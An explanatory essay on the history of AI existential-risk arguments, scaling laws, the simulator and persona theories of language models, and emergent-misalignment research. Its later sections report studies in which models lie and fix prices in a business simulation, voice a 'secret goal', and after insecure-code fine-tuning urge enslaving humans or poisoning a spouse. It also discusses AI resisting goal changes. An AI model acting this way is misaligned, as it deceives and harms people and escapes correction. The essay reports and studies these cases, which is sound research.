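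Soares didn't expect anyone to set up such a scheme. He wanted states to enforce a worldwide shutdown as a last resort, because his research hadn't solved the problem and states were the only available means of coordination. He still doubted it would work.

In 2022 Yudkowsky announced, in a post with the half-joking title "Death With Dignity", that MIRI didn't expect to solve alignment in time. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Under his proposal, states would track the chips and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with an airstrike. He and Soares repeated the call for a halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

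His support for a treaty fits his 2011 account of his politics better than it first appears. If government action goes wrong 90% of the time, it's a bad way to make housing cheaper, but a 10% chance of survival is still better than almost none. Enforcement also partly answers the objection from his 2008 chapter, because a few powerful states could stop a country that refused to cooperate. A treaty threatens liberty less than a Sysop or a pivotal act, since it divides power among several governments and only has to prevent one kind of activity. It would still require permanent monitoring of computing power around the world.

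### Libertarians against a halt

Peter Thiel, who had helped fund the Singularity Institute, came to fear that kind of control more than AI. *The Washington Post* reported that in private lectures in 2025 he warned that the Antichrist of Christian prophecy would now be someone who wanted to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example. He thought fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government. This is the libertarian objection to a singleton, put in religious terms. It is a reason to worry about how a halt would be enforced, but it doesn't reduce the risk from AI itself.

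Accelerationists are more hopeful about AI and want it to develop as fast as possible. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen used Hayek's argument against central planning and claimed that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. Carlsmith thinks most accelerationists simply expect growth to be good and trust decentralized decisions more than central control. A few, such as the philosopher Nick Land, seem loyal to competition itself, wherever it leads. Hayek's argument explains why a market can supply bread better than a government ministry can, but it doesn't show that a market will avoid a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage.

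Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* raises another difficulty for this camp. If an AI company might gain control of the world, leaving it alone could produce the central power that libertarians most want to prevent. The article's main example is Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who opposes nearly all AI regulation. When he called for guardrails against catastrophic risks in 2026, many accelerationists treated him as a traitor. Ball replied to the article that he didn't think a singleton, a single power in control of the world, was likely. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which changed many people's lives without their consent but ultimately for the better. He added that a reasonable person at the time might still have opposed it.

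## Expected routes to AGI, from brain emulation to scaled pretraining

A route to AGI is a way people might build it. The route matters to the case for existential risk because it affects where the AGI's goals come from, how well its makers understand it and how much warning they get. Before 2012, writers mostly discussed four routes: programs designed by hand, simulated evolution, copies of human brains, and programs that learn more as computers get cheaper.

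### Four routes

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed in the 1970s that computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. His student, the roboticist Hans Moravec, recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) McCarthy's humorous estimate that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Seed AI was a version of this route. A mind built by hand would have the parts its designers chose, including its goal. So the natural safety work was to choose a goal before anyone wrote the program, and to prove that the program would keep that goal when it changed itself. AGI could also come with very little warning, because a small group with ordinary computers might have the last missing idea.

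Simulated evolution requires much less understanding. Programmers generate many programs, test them, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that re-running the evolution of nervous systems on Earth would stay out of reach even if Moore's law held for another century, though a more efficient search might need far less computing power. A mind produced this way would have whatever drives had helped its ancestors pass the tests. Safety researchers would have no written goal to check, so they would have to design the tests carefully, keep the programs confined and examine the survivors.

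Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote a roadmap for it, *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop in Oxford the year before. They distinguished a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the causes inside it. They argued that people could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, much as someone can copy a book in a language they can't read. A database of the brain's low-level parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment would be enough. They also thought emulation had a clearer goal than AI, where researchers couldn't measure how far they were from success.

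An emulation would begin with a person's values, so its builders would avoid much of the difficulty of giving it values. But somebody would have to choose the person, and a kind person might not stay kind after being copied a million times or sped up a thousandfold. People who expected this route therefore had reason to study the rights of copies, who would control them, and how an economy would work if employers could duplicate a worker. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from emulation research to be useful in AI, and Bostrom later worried that someone would use them to build a brain-like machine that wasn't a faithful copy of anyone.

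The fourth route depended on hardware. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives about 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec expected computers costing about $1,000 to reach this speed in the 2020s.

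Moravec noticed that faster computers changed how people wrote programs. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. When computers became about ten times faster, programs appeared that had too many settings to adjust by hand, so they learned unusual typefaces from examples. He expected robot makers to do the learning once, on large computers at a factory, and then copy the results into vast numbers of robots. This is close to how companies now train a model and run many copies of it.

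A mind of this kind would learn its skills and habits from examples, and its makers might not be able to identify them by inspecting the finished machine. Burden and colleagues describe safety work before 2014 as largely theoretical, even though the obvious approach was to train systems and see what they learned.

### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey they sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked which approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose more than one approach.

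| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine parts such as memory and planning) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method that nobody yet knows | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
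| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets turned out to be the main ingredients, and more than a third of respondents chose each one. But the published figures don't show how many chose all three, and those who chose "neural networks" may have been thinking of something very different from a language model.

The response rate was 31%, or 170 of 549 people, and it varied a lot between the groups.

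| Group | Asked | Replied |
|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) |
| People at two conferences on AGI in Oxford in 2012 | 111 | 72 (65%) |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 (10%) |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) |

About two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, so the totals are a poor guide to the field. For example, 46% of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation, but none of the most cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom found no significant differences between the groups on the other approaches. The AGI group also put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24% on average if such a machine were built, three times the most cited authors' average.

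### When games looked like the way forward

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself, with a reward for winning. The next year AlphaGo Zero learned to play even better without human games. Other systems trained by reward reached human level at most Atari games and beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2.

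One could easily imagine the same method moving from board games to video games, then to simulated worlds and finally to the real world. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) described DeepMind as expecting to find the right algorithms for each of the brain's functions in turn, and to scale up each one once it worked. The resulting system would have been quite like Omohundro's chess robot, because it would have been trained to get the highest possible score.

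Safety researchers began to study learning systems directly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five practical research problems about accidents, some of which came from giving a system the wrong objective. For example, a robot rewarded only for clearing up dirt might knock over a vase in its way. At MIRI, Taylor and colleagues (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning advanced learning systems. They wanted methods that would still work on much more capable systems, so they considered it unsatisfactory to depend on a system never discovering some fact or thinking of some strategy.

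In November 2016 Christiano considered what would happen if AGI needed no new ideas about how intelligence works, only existing methods and more computing power. He called this prosaic AGI and gave it a chance of more than 10%. If prosaic AGI was possible, he thought there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. He thought reinforcement learning was the most likely way to take such a system beyond human ability.

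His example was an automated company trained to maximise profit. While the system is weak, its shareholders can control its computers and its reward, and the courts can punish it if it breaks the law. A much stronger system might outcompete human firms, influence governments and manipulate people. Its shareholders could easily measure profit, but they would have no ready way to train it to do what they actually wanted.

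Christiano argued that researchers could work on alignment before AGI existed. They could already write code that might become superhuman at some task with enough computing power, but nobody could write code for the leading alignment proposals. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would be about ten times as valuable if AI arrived within 15 years as if it arrived later. On that guess, even a 10% chance of early arrival accounts for slightly more than half of the work's expected value (0.1 × 10 = 1, compared with 0.9 × 1 = 0.9).

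Some MIRI researchers thought that nobody could align a prosaic AGI and that people would first need a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. If this one had none, it would be vital to find out early, because only an agreement between developers could prevent disaster. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records his view that AI resembling current systems would be easier to align than MIRI believed.

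Christiano was right to take existing methods seriously, but the first systems with broad abilities learned by predicting text. Developers added most of the reinforcement learning afterwards.

### Predicting the next token

A language model processes the sentence "Each ticket cost £4, so the three friends paid £12" as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After the second pound sign, a model that has learned only that prices are often small whole numbers might give "12" a 5% chance, while one that can multiply might give it 90%.

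Training measures the error as a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss here is about 3.0 for the model that guesses and 0.1 for the one that multiplies. After each batch of text, training slightly changes the model's internal numbers, called parameters, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

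When a sentence in the training text contains a multiplication problem and its answer, the model gets a lower loss by learning to multiply, even if nobody has labeled it as one. The internet contains an enormous number of such sentences.

Gwern used a rough scale to explain how far this could go. A model with no information about text needs 8 bits to predict each character, equivalent to the answers to eight yes-or-no questions. Learning which letters are common brings this down to around 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation brings it to 3 or 4. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2. After that the gains are tiny. For example, a model that always uses the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that picks pronouns at random. People manage about 0.7 bits, and Gwern argued that closing the last small gap between models and people requires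 most of what is usually called intelligence, such as following an argument or knowing that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt.

Even if perfect prediction requires understanding, training may never bring a model close to perfect prediction, which is why Gwern had long doubted the argument. Getting close might take more text than exists, or the model might keep memorising facts because that lowers the loss faster than learning to reason does. Only experiments could show how quickly the loss would fall.

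### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, ran those experiments at OpenAI. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve. If N is the number of parameters and L is the loss, then

L(N) ∝ N^−0.076

provided the model has enough data and trains for long enough. With ten times as many parameters, the loss is multiplied by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, so it falls by about 16%.

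| Parameters multiplied by | Loss as a share of what it was |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 59% |
| about 9,000 | 50% |

These returns diminish steeply but predictably. A company can train several small models, draw the curve and estimate the loss of a model a hundred times as expensive before paying for it. Kaplan's team found similar curves for data and computing power. They also found that a model's shape, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, made little difference. This would have surprised anyone who expected progress to depend on clever design.

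Kaplan and colleagues (2020) wrongly advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which took the same amount of computing but had four times as many parameters and was trained on less than a quarter of the text.

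Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan's team adjusted the size of the training steps, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. Another difference, according to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), is that Kaplan's team didn't count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of the total in small models.

Hoffmann's team also included a fixed amount of loss that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The loss curve must therefore flatten eventually, as Kaplan's team had said. It also doesn't show at what point a model will learn to multiply.

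### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether it could pick up a task from its prompt, without further training. For instance, they might give it several English sentences with French translations, then another English sentence to translate. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score beat those of systems trained specifically for such questions that, like GPT-3, couldn't look anything up. GPT-3 could also do some three-digit arithmetic, but it did poorly on some tests of whether one statement follows from another.

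Earlier systems had usually needed thousands of examples for each new task. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that people at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that these abilities came just from a larger model and more data, and that several expected the trend to continue.

The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) had already argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that this pattern recurred throughout the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built systems around what people knew about the problem. This helped at first, but general methods that could use much more computing power later overtook those systems. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seemed to improve without limit with more computing power. He didn't single out text prediction, and in a 2025 interview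 he doubted that language models were the answer, because they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience.

After GPT-3, Gwern made a stronger claim, the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a design that can grow, they can train ever larger networks on ever more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well at all the tasks. Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 had taken only about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 could write poems, translate and answer questions, rather than just play Go, largely because of what it had trained on.

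The scaling laws have held up well since then. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they have held across six orders of magnitude in model size, but warns that they are an observed pattern and could break down. The scaling laws also predict technical measures, not usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as they predicted.

The best scores that models reach for a given amount of pretraining have also been fairly stable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated these ceilings from about 7,000 model versions and tested the estimates on later releases. On four of six benchmarks, the estimates were off by less than two percentage points. In mathematics, though, newer models kept beating the old ceiling, so something besides the amount of pretraining was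 improving them.

Developers now also scale up reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that the best share of computing power to use for it rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny, so the trend may not hold for larger ones. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) fits curves to small runs and checks them against runs with ten times the computing power, as Kaplan's successors do for pretraining. The strong hypothesis therefore looks right about general methods and computing power, but predicting text was not enough on its own.

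### Who saw it coming?

Moravec has the best claim to have foreseen the route. By the early 2020s, graphics cards for home computers could do 100 trillion simple neural-network operations per second, at roughly the price he had predicted. Such a card would have needed about 100 years to train GPT-3. But Moravec had suggested that the factory's computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's, and a computer 1,000 times as powerful as the card could have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks.

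His earlier forecasts were less impressive. By his own account, he thought in 1974 that an Apollo-scale effort could provide enough computing power in about ten years, and by the end of the 1970s he was hoping for a supercomputer in about 20 years. His estimate of the power required also rose a hundredfold between 1974 and the 1990s. Both early dates depended on spending that never came, which partly excuses them, but quoting only the 1998 paper makes his record look better than it was. He was also predicting when the hardware would be cheap enough, which is easier than predicting what people would do with it.

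Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote at the end of 2011 that his average estimate for human-level AGI was 2028. Most experts expected a much longer wait. At a 2006 conference for the 50th anniversary of AI research, 123 people answered a question about when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 50 said it would take more than 50 years, and another 50 said never.

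People who expected missing insights were partly right. GPT-3 used the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017, long after McCarthy's joke. Gwern thinks transformers mostly save computing power and that older networks would probably have worked too, at greater expense. If so, the field lacked money and the confidence to spend it, rather than an insight. But people may train a large model only once an idea makes it affordable, so the dispute is partly about whether such an idea counts as an insight.

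The early safety community took the possibility of AGI within a lifetime seriously when many experts dismissed it. It was much worse at predicting the route, since most of its technical work was about programs whose designers would understand them. Being right about the possibility doesn't make up for this error, because much of the community's advice depended on the route.

Even the enthusiasts for scale were surprised. Gwern had been highly sceptical of scaling in 2004, and in 2020 knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern predicted that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly. Gwern later called this prediction the forecast's most important mistake, because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and its competitors rushed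 to follow. Gwern's guess that mathematics might be close to a breakthrough was much more accurate.

A sceptical essay written after GPT-3, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that bigger models wouldn't be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 wasn't, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. These predictions are hard to reconcile with the research tasks that OpenAI's agents now complete unaided. But those agents had a great deal of reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the essay allowed that language models might become parts of an AGI.

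Many researchers brought their forecasts forward after 2020. Between 2020 and 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for AI that transforms the world from about 2050 to about 2040. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023. The date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the first survey to 2047 in the second.

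Research plans changed too. In December 2020, MIRI announced that the main theoretical work it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and its first major report was about how to get a trained model to reveal the information it contains. After ChatGPT's release, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab and told the combined lab to build a competing language model, which became Gemini.

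Whole brain emulation remains far off. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain. It has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Gwern suggested in 2022 that the success of language models was holding back attempts to train AI on recordings of brain activity. Such recordings are scarce and expensive, and people had already put a great deal of their thinking into text that computers could read.

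## What learning from human text changed in the argument

To predict human writing well, a language model has to predict what people praise, forbid and regret, as well as what they know. Few early writers expected machines to learn so much about human values before becoming dangerous, and some critics conclude that the case for existential risk rested on a mistake. But the claim that a model "has learned human values" can mean several things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

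### Four claims

A language model controlling a rescue robot at the burning building in Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump story might represent human values, in the sense that something inside it distinguishes a safe rescue from one that injures the trapped mother. It might be able to state those values, giving a sensible answer when asked which rescue is better. Its behaviour might follow them, so that the robot carries her out gently. And its behaviour might continue to follow them in conditions unlike its training, or after it becomes clever enough to invent rescues that no firefighter has considered.

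None of these guarantees the next. A corrupt customs officer can know and recite the rules without following them, and an honest one may still take a large enough bribe.

| Claim | What the early case said | What language models show so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents human values | A superintelligence would, but a weaker machine might not | Models do this well before superintelligence |
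| It can state them | Getting a usable statement would be hard | Models judge everyday cases about as well as an ordinary person |
| Its behaviour follows them | This needs a solution to alignment, and an unsafe machine might pretend | It usually does after further training, with serious exceptions |
| This holds under new conditions and greater ability | This is very hard, and people may get only one attempt | It sometimes fails under new conditions, and nobody can yet test it on a superintelligence |

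### Barnett's criticism and MIRI's reply

Matthew Barnett set out the criticism in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that MIRI's researchers had worried about two separate problems. One was specifying human values, which meant producing a function that could rate how good any outcome was. The other was building a machine that would pursue whatever the function rated highly. By 2023 people could describe an outcome to OpenAI's GPT-4 and get a judgment close to an ordinary person's. Barnett concluded that specifying values was turning out much easier than MIRI had expected, and that its researchers should become more optimistic.

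Barnett didn't accuse them of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people. A machine could understand human values perfectly and still be useless as a guide to them, because it might lie or stay silent. He was impressed that GPT-4 gave its judgments openly, in words people could check.

Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought that giving a machine accurate beliefs is straightforward in theory, but that shaping its preferences is hard, and that the complexity of human values makes it harder. A process that chose at random would get a machine's goal right half the time if the goal depended on one yes-or-no choice, but only about once in 10^30 attempts if it depended on 100 such choices and all of them had to be right.

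Barnett's side answered that language models make the target much easier to describe. A programmer can give the machine a short instruction to do whatever a language model calls good, rather than spelling out 100 choices. One of MIRI's defenders replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good would be just as short, and nobody would think it solved alignment. Others found the comparison unfair, because a stranger on the phone can't follow a machine's reasoning, while a language model could be part of the machine and check every step.

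The comparison does underrate language models as advisers. But Yudkowsky's point was that even the shortest instruction is useless unless it becomes the machine's actual goal.

Ordinary human judgment may also not be good enough once a powerful machine starts searching for plans that score well. Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand more than human-level judgment, and he rightly noted that Yudkowsky's essay on the Outcome Pump was about the judgments "you would make". But a machine that searches hard for high scores needs a better judge than a person making everyday choices does, because the search will turn up rare mistakes. Suppose a model gives top marks to one disastrous plan in every 10,000. Someone who asks it about ten plans has only a 0.1% chance of meeting such a mistake, but a machine that searches a million plans for the highest score will find about 100.

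### What they wrote at the time

The older texts Barnett collected support parts of both accounts. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he mentioned was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about, but he also said researchers would have to connect the machine's choices correctly to whatever values it had learned.

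MIRI's 2017 technical agenda called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a form a machine could use. The agenda also warned that a machine clever enough to work out those intentions wouldn't necessarily pursue them, just as people who understand evolution still use contraception.

Barnett is right that MIRI treated specifying values as a hard problem in itself. Yudkowsky is also right that MIRI expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that MIRI's researchers had said for years that it would have to care about what they want too.

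The remaining disagreement is mostly about when a machine would come to understand people. In a disputed passage of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI that pursues its goal of making people happy by reducing them to a recording of one drugged experience, repeated endlessly. An imaginary reader objects that a superintelligence must know nobody wanted this. Bostrom answers that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but that its goal is to make people happy, not to do what its programmers meant. Taken alone, the passage supports Yudkowsky's account almost word for word.

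The blogger JDP cited the same passage as a prediction that had failed, which confused several readers. He explained that Bostrom's answer assumes the machine's goal is already fixed by the time it can understand what people meant. If a machine understands people before then, its makers can use that understanding to set the goal.

Another part of the book supports this reading. *Superintelligence 20*, a post from an online reading group, quotes Bostrom's worry that an unintelligent agent might be unable to "represent any humanly meaningful value", while a superintelligent one might resist attempts to change it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, had described the same order of events in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". In it, a programmer with an imperfect grasp of human values writes the seed AI's goal, and the machine keeps pursuing that mistaken goal long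 after it understands those values better than the programmer did.

That order made sense for seed AI. Companies now train a model on human text until it represents kindness fairly well, then train it to be kind while it is still too weak to stop them. This adds a middle period to Bostrom's dilemma that he didn't discuss in that passage. One of MIRI's defenders against Barnett admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at science.

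This is a gap in the early case, and it removes one reason to expect failure. But it is little comfort if the later training works badly or if developers can't tell whether it has worked. MIRI's defenders said language models were a small reason for optimism, but deep learning was a much larger reason for pessimism because nobody can read a trained network the way a programmer reads code.

### Alignment by default

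Some people go further and expect alignment by default, meaning that ordinary training will make AI systems safe enough without any major discovery. The idea is older than ChatGPT. In about 2015, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Ben Goertzel described the AI researcher Richard Loosemore's argument that if people teach an AGI certain values and it acts on them in many situations, it probably has those values in general. In "Alignment by Default" (2020), John Wentworth suggested that a system trained only to predict might form a concept of human values, and that a little further training might turn this concept into its goal. He also saw that this could fail if "what people will approve of" fit the further training better than "what is good for people".

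In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* (2024), Barnett accepted that GPT-4's good behaviour could be fake, but thought it more plausible that alignment generalises well, as many other properties of trained models do. He also explained how alignment might extend to machines far beyond human ability. Judging an action is usually easier than thinking of it, so people could supervise an AI slightly smarter than themselves, which could then help them supervise the next one, and so on.

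One reader replied that OpenAI researchers had already tried a version of this, using small models to supervise larger ones through a chain of intermediate sizes. The chain helped with chess puzzles, but not with predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Faults could also build up. If each step had a 5% chance of adding a serious fault that nobody caught, a 20-step chain would have only a 36% chance of avoiding one.

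Whether a model "really" cares may be impossible to settle, and the answer may not matter much for safety. Vojta Kovarik, commenting on Barnett's earlier essay, was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but thought the important question was whether powerful models would do so robustly. A model that nobody could trick into breaking its rules, even without separate filters on its input and output, would have been evidence that they would.

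### A model that produces characters

The same language model can write as a nurse or a murderer, so it is unclear whose values to ask about. The pseudonymous researcher janus developed this idea in the essay "Simulators" (2022), published almost three months before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander's summary, *Janus Simulators*, lists three kinds of AI that earlier writers had discussed: agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. janus argued that a model like GPT-3 is none of these and is closer to the laws of physics, which apply equally to rocks and to people with goals but have no goals of their own. In this account, the model is the simulator, and the characters it produces, which janus called simulacra, may have goals.

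Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a similar argument in "Role play with large language models" (2023), using the game of twenty questions. A chatbot can say it has thought of an object and answer questions about it. But if the user regenerates its last reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the answers, because it never settled on one. Similarly, a model hasn't settled on a single character at the start of a conversation, and each new line of text rules some characters out. Shanahan and his co-authors warned that role play can still do harm. A chatbot playing a character afraid of being shut down could act on that fear if it had access to email or a bank account, even if nothing in the model felt afraid.

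The blogger nostalgebraist asked in "the void" (2025) where the character of the AI assistant came from. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic gave a model 14 sample conversations with a helpful AI and had it continue in the same style. No such assistant existed, so the model had to infer its character from science fiction and from people who do similar work. *LLMs roleplay characters* argues that later chatbots have the same problem, because most companies decided that the assistant should be cheerful, truthful and unlikely to embarrass them, but left the model to infer what sort of person behaves that way.

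*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) turned these ideas into a working theory at Anthropic. According to the theory, a language model learns to produce many personas, or consistent characters, during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain some odd behaviour that nobody had trained for. For example, a Claude model running a small vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

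It is uncertain how complete this theory is. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, the model had to continue a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would solve a harmless probability problem, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave heads an 88% chance of coming next and tails 1%. Before its later training, the same model typically gave each about 50% across 50 versions of the test. A neutral simulator should treat the coin as fair, so the later training had also changed how the model predicted the user's words, not only the Assistant's. But the bias favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, so it is not evidence of a hidden, alien goal. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more training by reward could make models less like characters from human writing.

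### Human virtues, human vices and fictional machines

An AI trained on human writing may turn out recognisably human, which is a reason for hope. Yudkowsky feared a mind with no trace of the love and friendship that evolution happened to give people. A language model has at least learned about both from what people wrote, and later training can draw on that. If their theory holds, Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment. Developers could then look for the internal patterns that appear when a model reads about human liars, and check whether they also appear when it speaks as the Assistant. The team admits that the patterns carried over from pretraining may just be the ones researchers find easiest to recognise.

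A human-like model can still be dangerous, because people lie, bear grudges and abuse power. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize a business's profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Many novels also have helpful characters who turn bad, and a model that has learned this plot could act it out.

A model's training identifies the Assistant as an AI, and most famous AIs in fiction are dangerous. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model added "making paperclips". Its later training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the idea almost certainly came from texts about AI risk.

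So a chatbot's statement that it wants to survive or take over the world may be weak evidence for Omohundro's theory of drives. The system could have worked out the advantages of power for itself, or it could be imitating a film or an essay by Yudkowsky. Imitation can be dangerous too, but it has a different remedy, because developers can change which stories a model learns from but not how useful power is.

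### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues at Truthful AI, a research group in Berkeley, found by accident how easily a model's character can change. They were studying fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that they collected 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on these examples, then asked it questions unrelated to programming.

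The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, and its behavior also changed outside coding. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested poisoning an unwanted husband. It gave clearly malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set. According to *Nature*'s press release on the published study, the original GPT-4o gave such answers to 0% of the selected questions. The team called this wider change emergent misalignment.

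According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models didn't turn malicious when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So the malicious behavior came from what the insecure code implied about whoever wrote it, not from the code alone.

A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1% probability to the assistant in a conversation being malicious. A malicious assistant puts a flaw in half its programs, and a well-meaning one does so accidentally in 1%. One flawed program raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user asks for flawed code, both kinds of assistant will supply it, so the probability stays at 1%. Training doesn't perform this calculation, and GPT-4o changed less completely, as most of its answers remained harmless. But persona selection predicts the direction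 of the change, and that asking for the flaws should prevent it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the new character inside the model, using a tool that splits a network's activity into separate features, about 2.1 million of them. The feature with the strongest effect was one they called a toxic persona. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the fine-tuned versions behave better. Training on bad advice about health, law or car repair caused misalignment, just as training on insecure code did. After insecure-code training, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment.

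*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. In one of these models, turning up a single feature produced malicious answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for the most misaligned of the fine-tuned models. A search of a million web documents for text that activated such features found recurring stories about villains, domination and "harmful agency". Training on those documents didn't reliably make a model malicious, but training on questions and answers that another AI had written from the same material did. Training on stories about villains therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and the conversational form or the AI's phrasing must add something.

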